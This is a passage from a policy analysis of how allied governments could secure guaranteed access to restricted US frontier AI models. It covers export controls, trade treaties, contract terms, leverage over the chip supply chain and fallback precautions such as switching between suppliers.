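Commerce drafted a replacement in early 2026 whose requirements depended on the size of a purchase rather than the buyer's country. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get quick approval. Buyers placing larger orders would have to accept inspections by US officials. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more chips in one country would have to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have to give security assurances. The department withdrew the draft in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

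If each chip used as much power as Nscale planned for at Loughton, 200,000 chips would draw about 430 megawatts. A gigawatt data centre would therefore have exceeded the top threshold of 200,000 chips, and a country offering one to a developer would have had to negotiate with the US government. Leicht advises countries to avoid such negotiations.

In January 2026, the administration imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips imported into the United States for customers elsewhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified* (2026). The tariff made those chips cost more abroad. That week, the administration also eased the licensing of some advanced chip exports to China.

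Washington's main effort to promote sales is the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technology, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Pillsbury (2026) says the packages that Commerce selects may get faster licensing, help from US officials in winning contracts and referrals for federal finance. The International Trade Administration (2026), which runs the programme, had received 78 applications by 6 July. These benefits go to the exporters, so a government that buys a package would still have to negotiate its own access guarantee.

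By July, Axios was reporting that the White House judged allies by how much they could help the United States win the AI race. The White House was rejecting Europe's AI rules and withholding the strongest models while signing supply chain agreements with the same governments. Helberg is sceptical of international bodies that set rules but willing to discuss joint work on cyber threats, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). An ally seeking restricted models for its power grid would probably do best to raise the request in discussions about cyber threats.

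### What Washington has asked for

Washington made its clearest demand of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. To get chips from Nvidia and Cerebras, they reportedly had to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent on their own. Under the same terms, other buyers would need twice the capital, or about $100 billion for a gigawatt at home and the matching American investment. Few middle powers outside the Gulf could raise that much. Tom's Hardware says the terms would double a buyer's costs, but this overstates the burden because the buyer would own an American asset that could earn money.

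The Gulf deals also tied the region's infrastructure to American instead of Chinese technology, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Emirates got chips in return, but in September Anthropic was still reserving its newest restricted model for US organisations. Emirati official Omran Sharaf told Axios in July that trusted partners should help design controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

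Through Pax Silica, Washington asks governments for cooperation more than money. Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* support working together more closely on investment security and on enforcing their rules to protect sensitive technology. In return, they "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. The declaration does not define a trusted partner, set a date or provide a remedy, so no government could use it to demand access to a model. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the group unfocused and object to its exclusion of Canada and Mexico.

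In June, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. They committed to favoring growth-friendly policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The EU is unlikely to weaken its laws in exchange for access. A Commission spokesperson told Axios that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation".

The Commission nevertheless signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the EU on 25 June, when Fable 5 was still unavailable. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions stronger supply chains and new opportunities for business. Signing did not visibly improve access. Commerce lifted its controls five days later, after negotiating with Anthropic. In July the EU was still asking for Mythos, though it had GPT-5.5-Cyber from OpenAI, which partly filled the gap.

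In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments, among them Japan, Australia and South Korea. The draft warns that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it says, according to The Jerusalem Post. The draft does not name China, but its immediate target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Beijing had launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both that organization and Pax Silica.

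The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department would send it or whether it might change first. Brookings notes that "duplicative" could also describe a project that Europe and Japan set up without China. A government that received such a letter would need to ask what the letter covered before promising anything.

On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, signed a further declaration in San Francisco. It proposes five working groups, including one on adopting advanced AI, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments. Signatories might be able to raise access in the adoption group, but the EU has not signed.

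### American buyers first

If computing power runs short, Congress could require companies to put American customers ahead of foreign ones. The GAIN AI Act would have done this for chips. An early version would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to Americans before selling them to any other country, including allies, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. The Senate passed a version in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* says that this version applied to sales to about two dozen "countries of concern", including China.

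Chipmakers would have had to certify that Americans had been offered the chips first and, according to Baker Botts' *"America First" for AI Chips*, that they had no backlog of American orders and did not foresee one. During a long shortage, a law like this would work more like an export ban than a rule giving Americans priority, because some American company is always waiting for chips and few exporters could honestly sign the certification.

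The White House opposed the measure because it conflicted with the plan to sell American chips worldwide, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). In December 2025, people familiar with the talks expected Congress to leave it out of the final bill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025). Its sponsor had by then introduced a separate bill aimed at countries under arms embargoes, and was still promoting it in June 2026, according to Senator Jim Banks's website (2026).

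The House put three other export bills into its defence bill in December 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Together they would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would speed up AI exports to allies.

None of these proposals would ration the use of models, but Congress could apply the same idea there by requiring developers to serve waiting American customers first. A parity clause would then conflict with US law during a shortage, when foreign customers needed it.

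### What governments could withhold or offer

No government is publicly known to have used any of the following to secure access to a model. The G7 leaders came closest when they discussed access at Evian, but they reached no firm result. The timings in the table are rough estimates based on how each industry works.

| Source of leverage | Main holders | How soon it would hurt the US | Likely retaliation |
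|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands, Japan, Germany | A year or more for new machines, sooner if maintenance stopped | Controls on the American technology inside the machines |
| Memory chips | South Korea | Weeks to months, depending on stocks | Tariffs, or limits on chipmaking tools and AI chips |
| Materials and minerals | Japan, Australia, Kazakhstan | Months, depending on stocks | Tariffs or loss of joint investment |
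| Industrial data and manufacturing | Japan, South Korea, Germany | Years | Probably little |
| Market size | The EU above all | As contracts come up for renewal | Tariffs and trade disputes |
| Investment in developers | Gulf states, Singapore | At the next funding round | Closer screening of their investments |
| Joint negotiation | The EU, Japan, South Korea and others | Depends on what the group withholds | Private deals for members that leave, or conditions on chips and cloud services |
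| A turn to China | Any country | Slowly, apart from the political shock | Exclusion from Pax Silica, less security cooperation |

South Korea could probably cause harm faster by withholding memory chips than the Netherlands could by withholding chipmaking machines. AI chips use large amounts of fast memory, so production would slow once stocks ran out, while chip factories could keep using the machines they already have. But existing data centres would keep running in either case, and Korean companies would lose some of their best customers.

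China showed that withholding materials can be a serious weapon when it restricted critical minerals in response to President Trump's tariffs. But China has near-monopolies in several minerals, and its economy is much larger than Australia's or Kazakhstan's, so it can withstand more retaliation.

Governments would do better to offer industrial data than to threaten to withhold it, because a developer that doesn't get Japanese factory data today loses only a future product. Federated training can improve a shared model without moving a company's raw data out of its plant. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors, is building models for robots and factories. It plans to finish its robotics model around the 2030 financial year and intends to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to US export policy.

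The EU's market could matter sooner. Its public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, according to Brookings. If they made access terms a condition of 1 per cent of this spending, the condition would apply to €20 billion a year, twice the total public money on offer for the EU's planned AI gigafactories. But international procurement rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, and Europeans would hurt themselves if they stopped buying the best product. A condition that all suppliers could meet, such as giving notice before withdrawing access, would be easier to defend than a ban on American models.

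Investment gives less influence than its size might suggest. Gulf money helps developers expand, but a minority shareholder can't tell a company to disobey an export order. An investor could ask for an access guarantee when it invests, because it would have less to offer afterwards.

Joint negotiation could make the other threats more serious. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea acted together, the United States would struggle to replace their machines, materials and memory chips at once. But members would disagree about how much risk to take, and France initially opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica. Washington could also offer one country a better deal to leave the group. Brookings suggests giving members a reason to stay by making access to shared computers and public contracts depend on continued contributions.

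### How much did ASML help the Dutch?

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. If any middle power's supply chain position gives it influence over the United States, the Netherlands' position should. Dylan tested this in *Challenges to Chokepoints* by interviewing former senior US and Dutch officials about export talks between 2022 and 2024.

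The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China some of its older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. It first restricted its own equipment makers in October 2022, partly to show that Americans would share the cost. The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and Dutch controls followed in June. ASML could still make some deliveries under licence, and China's share of its sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

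Dylan found that the governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, so this may not be the successful bargaining it appears to be. The Dutch government revoked some of the licences soon after American officials learned how many machines were going to China. In October 2023, the United States extended its own controls to even older ASML machines, and the Dutch adopted matching rules the following year.

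The former US officials held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its allies' goodwill. None cited fear of Dutch retaliation, and several later wished they had pushed harder. Washington had what one official called a "pistol on the table": it could claim control over ASML's exports under US law, because ASML gets its light sources from San Diego and relies on other American technology.

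The Dutch were resisting an American demand in those talks. They would find it harder to demand access to a model, because they would have to start the dispute themselves. The Trump administration also seems less concerned about goodwill. But the roughly 70 extreme ultraviolet machines ASML makes each year are becoming more valuable as demand for AI chips grows.

Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if it meets three conditions: the other side can't easily replace what the middle power controls, the other side would lose more from a cut-off, and the middle power can withstand retaliation, including in unrelated areas such as finance and defence. The Netherlands meets the first condition because of ASML but probably fails the other two.

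### South Korea compared with Britain

US dependence on South Korean memory chips did not keep SK Telecom in Glasswing in 2026. The company lost its place, reportedly at the White House's request, even though it belongs to the same group as SK Hynix, one of the main makers of memory for AI chips. Seoul is not known to have threatened to restrict memory exports, so the episode doesn't show how Washington would respond to an open threat.

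Britain has no comparable position in chip manufacturing, yet its AI Security Institute can test new American models before release. The White House interrupted this access in September but reportedly relented in October. The institute offers expertise that developers find useful. A country without a chip industry could build a testing team much faster than it could build an equivalent of ASML.

But this kind of access covers only testing, so British companies still couldn't use Mythos. Britain would also struggle to respond if Washington stopped the tests again. If it ended its cooperation, the developers would lose some useful advice and the institute would lose its access to the models. South Korea could at least delay a shipment that American companies needed, if it were willing to accept the consequences.

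### Would a threat to turn to China work?

The United States relies on its allies for chipmaking equipment, memory chips and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China. If Washington denied these allies frontier AI and Beijing offered it, they would have less reason to keep helping. In theory, the prospect of losing their help should persuade the United States to share its models.

The threat is hard to believe from Japan, South Korea or Australia, which depend on the United States for their defence. Carrying it out would also gain them little, since anyone can already download the best Chinese open-weight models. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, so an ally that broke with Washington could have restricted access to both American and Chinese AI.

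A smaller step is more believable. Canada reached a trade deal with China in January 2026 that lowered tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles, as Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* notes. Kazakhstan went further by joining both AI groups. The State Department responded by drafting a threat of exclusion and did not make a better offer.

Businesses can put pressure on Washington without any government making a threat. If enough of them choose Chinese models because American supply seems unreliable, US companies lose sales. The senators who attacked the diffusion rule in 2025 made a similar argument about Chinese substitutes, and the administration sided with them. But that dispute was mostly about chips, and the pressure came from American politicians, who may have more influence than foreign ministers.

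### Closer ties or more options?

Leicht favours closer integration. He wants his country to import the best American models and make itself useful to the companies that build them. This gives firms better tools now, while alternatives take years. Brookings expects the first EU gigafactories to open only around mid-2028, and many of the alternatives will probably run on American chips anyway.

Brookings prefers "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers would work within Pax Silica on supply chains but build their own capacity in areas such as models, data and cloud services. It worries that switching away from foreign companies will become harder as data builds up in their systems and staff learn to work with them. On this view, a country that waits until the next cut-off will find it much more expensive to leave.

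Supporters of keeping options open disagree about whether governments should threaten to use their hold over the supply chain. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider such a hold valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. Brookings says governments should not use it to apply pressure, because this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. The Dutch experience supports Brookings' caution about open threats, but a country can still benefit from being hard to replace.

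The case for integration depends on Washington rewarding its partners, and its record in 2026 was poor. Japan and South Korea had joined Pax Silica before June, but the directive made no exception for them. Supporters of integration could fairly reply that neither country had made its membership conditional on access. The next time Washington wants a partner to sign an agreement or adopt an export control, the partner could first ask for a written commitment on access to models.

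Washington could also punish governments for keeping their options open. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, the Canadian developer, told Axios that governments were joining the US-led Pax Silica group, working with American suppliers where possible and building around them where necessary. If the State Department enforced the August draft broadly, members of a joint European and Japanese AI project could lose their place in the group.

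## Would an access guarantee survive an order from Washington?

A developer's access guarantee would not survive a US order to cut off foreign users, because the developer would have to obey. The US government could make a stronger promise, but it usually keeps the right to change its mind. A country can seek four forms of promise.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What excuses a failure to supply | Remedy | How fast it works |
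|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a developer | The developer | A US order, under current standard terms | Usually none if the law forbade supply, otherwise limited damages | Months or years, in arbitration or court |
| Technology agreement between governments | Nobody, in law | Almost anything | Diplomatic complaint | When the other government agrees |
| Trade treaty | Both governments | A security exception | Trade retaliation after a ruling | Usually more than a year |
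| Standing licence or carve-out in US export rules | The Commerce Department, until it changes the rule | Withdrawal of the permission | A new application or a difficult lawsuit | From the first day of an order, if the permission still stands |

Only a standing licence or carve-out would let a developer lawfully keep serving foreign users on the day of an order. The other three could at best bring compensation or political pressure afterwards.

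### Why a contract gives way

Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend service if the law prohibits providing it, and the company accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. Anthropic may also suspend service if providing it would become materially more expensive. If a US order covered only some foreigners, Anthropic could arguably use this second ground to suspend customers it was still allowed to serve, because checking everyone's nationality would cost too much.

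Anthropic normally has to give 30 days' notice before ending a contract without cause. But another clause archived by ConductAtlas lets it end one immediately if it "reasonably believes" that the law prohibits the service, so it does not have to wait for a court to confirm that an order is valid. Even if Anthropic is liable, the customer can recover no more than it paid in the previous 12 months and nothing for lost profits, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*.

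OpenAI promises business customers slightly more. Its May 2026 terms state that it "will deliver the Services to Customer for the Services Term", according to ConductAtlas (2026), but this does not guarantee access to a particular model. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* describes a similar 12-month cap, compulsory arbitration and fees that are non-refundable by default. Customers remain bound by any minimum spending commitment. They are also responsible for their own compliance with trade law, so a Canadian company could not safely avoid an order by using an American partner's account.

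A government buying for a whole country could negotiate better terms than these, but it could not get a developer to promise to ignore an export order. An American court would not order a company to violate US export controls, and a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

Signing with a foreign subsidiary doesn't protect customers from losing access under an American order. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area contract with Anthropic Ireland. They might argue in a European court that an American order does not apply to an Irish company. If they won, they might get damages, but Anthropic Ireland would still depend on its American parent for the model. The EU has a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to obey certain US sanctions, mainly on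 Cuba and Iran. If the EU extended it to AI export orders, Anthropic Ireland would have to break either European or American law, and customers would still be without access to the model.

### Microsoft's promise to sue

Microsoft has gone further than most suppliers. RUSI recounts that the company published its European Digital Commitments after President Trump's tariffs of April 2025. In them, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, and said it would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if it lost in court.

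The promise is useful because Microsoft can afford a long lawsuit and a foreign ministry would struggle to bring one. But a company that sues still has to obey the order unless a judge suspends it. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts the Commerce Department from the usual rules on judicial review, so a challenger has to show something more serious than a poor decision, such as the department exceeding its powers. Legion LegalTech made that argument against the June directive on 23 June, 11 days after the order (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The department withdrew its controls a week later.

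Microsoft would have had little to challenge in court in June, because the order was addressed to Anthropic and left Microsoft's European data centres running. Customers there still lost Anthropic's new models. The backup code in Switzerland would not have helped them, because it is Microsoft's own and a cloud company cannot promise to hand over another developer's model. Microsoft's promise also does not cover customers in Japan, South Korea, Canada or Australia.

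It is also unclear how much the promise protects a single customer, because an order against one person or institution would not be an order to cease operations in Europe. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States had sanctioned, had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court.

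### The UK-US Technology Prosperity Deal

Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, on 18 September 2025. On AI, the two governments said they intended to run joint research programmes, help researchers get computing power and deepen the partnership between their AI testing institutes. They also planned to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models", according to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. The text contains no access guarantee or parity clause, and the plan to promote exports does not commit either government to ensuring supply to British customers.

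The deal creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither side to spend money. British minister Kanishka Narayan described it in January 2026 as a "political and policy-level understanding", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026).

Either government can end the deal in writing, and if they can't agree on a date, it ends after 180 days. This notice period offers almost no protection, because the deal becomes operative only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a broader trade agreement the two countries outlined in May 2025. The United States could therefore stop work at any time, without notice, by finding the progress inadequate.

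The United States suspended its technology deal with Britain on 16 December, 89 days after the signing. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, cited the section containing this condition, according to News Central TV's *UK Seeks Talks After US Halts Tech Deal*. He asked for "substantial progress" in the trade talks. US officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). The same outlet's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025) also lists digital regulation among the complaints. These complaints had little to do with whether Britain was a safe place to send AI, and the United States did not break the deal, because of how it was worded.

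Some of the work resumed. In February 2026, officials began discussing civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Christy of Reuters. By September, the two countries were due to sign agreements on fusion regulation and on a supercomputing partnership between British and American fusion laboratories, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026).

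There was less evidence of progress on running the deal as a whole. Under the text, a working group of ministers is expected within six months of the deal becoming operative. Members of Parliament repeatedly asked about the group. In April, Narayan mentioned discussions of "future governance and delivery timelines", according to Parallel Parliament. In a June answer, published in UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), the government reported only continuing ministerial talks and named no members.

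The British government has instead pointed to private investment. In May, the Department for Business and Trade told a parliamentary committee that US companies had committed £150 billion as part of the deal and that Google was on track to invest £5 billion. These companies can change their plans, as OpenAI did when it paused Stargate UK in April.

In August, Britain signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax after the Trump administration threatened 100 per cent tariffs and said the threat was "not a bluff", according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). The tax takes 2 per cent of what large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. As of 27 October, the UK-US tech deal had been only partly revived, and the disputes over the tax and online safety rules remained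 unresolved, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). Kirkwood asks whether Britain will give up some of its power to regulate technology in return for a deal with uncertain benefits.

The deal was not meant to guarantee access, so its pause doesn't show how Washington would treat an access guarantee, but it does show the danger of making one agreement depend on another. If Britain had obtained a promise of model access in this text, the United States could have suspended it over food standards. Cooperation that both sides wanted continued, and the two countries' AI testing institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, seven months after the pause.

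### Trade treaties and their security exceptions

Trade treaties bind governments in international law, but existing ones mostly oblige countries to let imports in. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) also restricts export bans, but it covers goods, and a model used over the internet is more like a service. The equivalent agreement on services has no general restriction on export bans. A country that wanted a treaty right to American models would therefore need a new clause obliging the United States to allow their supply.

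The new clause would almost certainly come with a security exception. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a government may take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long held that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies. WTO panels disagree with this view, and in a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed.

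The United States lost on this point in December 2022, when WTO panels rejected its claim that national security justified its steel and aluminium tariffs. The rulings came more than four and a half years after it imposed the tariffs in March 2018, whereas the June shutdown lasted 18 days. The United States then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because Washington had blocked the appointment of new members. The rulings never took effect.

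Some of America's trade agreements have even wider exceptions. The agreement with South Korea, in force since 2012, lets each side take whatever measures it considers necessary for its essential security. Under a footnote, if either government invokes the exception in arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". So if the agreement had given Seoul a right to Fable 5, Washington could have defeated a claim just by citing security. A Korean company couldn't sue under the agreement in an American court either, because the law that implements it bars private claims.

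A new treaty could have a narrower exception. It might require the United States to consult before restricting a model still on general sale to Americans, and to explain why a lesser measure would not work. Woodward and Rogoyski propose something similar, though not necessarily in a treaty. They want standing assurances like those for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria, advance consultation, remedies and exemptions for allies. The Pentagon already has security-of-supply arrangements with countries including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, under which partners can ask for priority on defence orders. Those arrangements are not legally binding, and Washington seems unlikely to accept stricter obligations for a technology it considers more sensitive.

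### A standing exemption from US export rules

A carve-out works differently because it changes the rule the developer must obey. The Commerce Department could state in its regulations that no licence is needed to serve a model to users in, say, Japan if the same model is on general sale in the United States. An order restricting foreigners' access would then not apply to customers in Japan. The carve-out would also have to cover letters sent to individual companies, since the June directive was such a letter.

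Washington has made comparable exceptions for close allies. In 2024, it removed most export licence requirements for Australia and Britain to support the AUKUS defence partnership. The Commerce Department can also act quickly. Two weeks after the June directive, it exempted selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees. It could have written a similar exemption for British or Japanese electricity companies.

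But the department's regulations say that it may revise, suspend or revoke licences and licence exceptions without notice. In August 2025 it revoked the open-ended approval that let the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix send American equipment to their factories in China. It gave them 120 days' notice, then replaced the approval with annual ones. A bank would still be far better off with four months' notice than with none, as in the June shutdown.

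Congress could make an exemption harder to withdraw by putting it in a statute. Rasser proposes a related reform, a new agency with legal powers to review AI security risks and impose proportionate emergency measures, such as ordering a developer to block hacking requests while leaving the rest of a model available. This would have suited most foreign users of Fable 5, who were not using it to look for software flaws. He also wants a path towards mutual recognition with allies, which might let a British security review count in the United States. Rasser's proposal would need new legislation, and a president might still use another emergency power.

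### Would American companies lobby for foreign customers?

Leicht doesn't expect a contract to overrule the US government. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he instead counted on US companies to lobby for continued access. But lobbying is least effective when officials are most frightened, because an official who allows the release of a dangerous model may be blamed for an attack, while someone else bears the cost of a lost Australian contract.

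The June shutdown gives both sides some evidence. Anthropic negotiated the return of Fable 5 to customers worldwide in under three weeks, despite its poor relations with the administration. According to RUSI, technology and security executives also signed a letter asking officials to lift the controls. But nobody had much chance to prevent the order. Rasser describes a 24-hour scramble before it, which was too little time for a foreign government to find out what was happening and organise a campaign. Lobbying is therefore more likely to shorten a shutdown than to prevent one.

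Companies with a stake in a developer don't always lobby in its favour. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models, yet Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took his researchers' findings about Fable 5 to the Treasury secretary. He may have had good security reasons, but a country that relies on corporate allies in Washington still has to allow for one of them raising concerns with the government. Competitors may also see an opportunity in an order that restricts only one developer.

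Leicht expects developers to lobby because they don't want to default on their promises, but under current terms like Anthropic's, a suspension that the law requires is not a default. The developer loses sales while the order lasts, but owes its customers nothing for the harm. It would have a stronger reason to lobby if its contracts required it to compensate customers for any interruption, whatever the cause. The developer can lawfully agree to this, because paying compensation is not an export.

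Leicht's case is strongest for ordinary commercial products and moderate security concerns. In a dispute over customs duties or a temporary chip shortage, a developer that would owe several allied countries money for cutting off access could probably get officials to listen. It would have much less influence if officials thought its model could shut down a power grid.

### Terms that limit the damage

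No access guarantee is completely safe, so a country should also negotiate what happens if one fails. Some useful terms and precautions already exist, but standard contracts don't offer the most protective ones.

| Term or precaution | Status in late 2026 | Could a US order defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before withdrawal | Standard at Anthropic, except where the law forbids service | Yes |
| Wind-down access | Proposed for AI | Yes, unless Washington allows it |
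| Continued use of older models | Happened in June, but not guaranteed | Yes, if the order names them |
| Closed models held in escrow | No known case for a frontier model | Usually |
| Open weights stored at home | Available now | Not for copies already downloaded |
| Compensation for any interruption | Proposed, and contrary to standard terms | No |
| Software that can switch suppliers | Available now | Only if the order covers every supplier |

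Woodward and Rogoyski advise customers to ask for notice and a transition period where they can get them. In a contract, these terms protect against a developer's commercial decisions. They can't keep a model running after an order from Washington, so a country would need to get wind-down rights from the US government. Sanctions policy provides a precedent, since the Treasury often issues temporary licences that let companies finish their business with a newly sanctioned firm. Officials would probably refuse such a licence for hacking tools, but they might give a hospital 30 days to move its records system to another model.

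Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, so a firm that had tested its software on Opus 4.8 and stayed with it could carry on as before. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns that the directive could matter especially to companies whose systems adopt the newest model automatically. A customer can reduce this risk by choosing when to upgrade and keeping the previous version ready. A contract could also bar the developer from retiring that version during a dispute.

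Businesses often place conventional software in escrow, leaving a copy with a third party who releases it if the supplier fails. For a closed frontier model, handing the parameters to a foreign customer after an order would itself be an export, so the escrow agent would have to hold the copy abroad beforehand. That would require the developer's trust and probably Washington's approval. Open weights are much easier to store, but a country also needs the hardware to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

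A refund covers only part of what an interruption costs. Suppose a company pays $1.2 million a year for a model and loses $20,000 in profit on each working day without it. An interruption as long as the one in June (18 calendar days, 12 of them working days) would cost the company $240,000. The refund for those 18 days would be about $59,000, roughly a quarter of that loss.

Developers would resist paying that much. A developer with $20 billion a year in foreign sales on these terms would owe almost $4 billion in compensation for an 18-day order. It might accept a smaller payment, or offer the term only to countries that host its data centres. It would also raise its prices to cover the risk. Still, even a modest payment would give the developer a reason to complain to Washington from the first day.

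Software that can switch between models is probably the most worthwhile of these precautions, because a company can set it up without anyone's permission. Leicht also recommends it as a defence against price rises. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest having at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and an open-weight model as a fallback. They note that the US government gives similar advice to its own national security agencies. In a June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, it tells the agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

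Switching still takes work, because a prompt that produces reliable results with one model may fail with another. An insurer that has never run its claims system on the fallback model could discover such failures only when it loses access to the original model. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want organisations with critical systems to practise the switch regularly.
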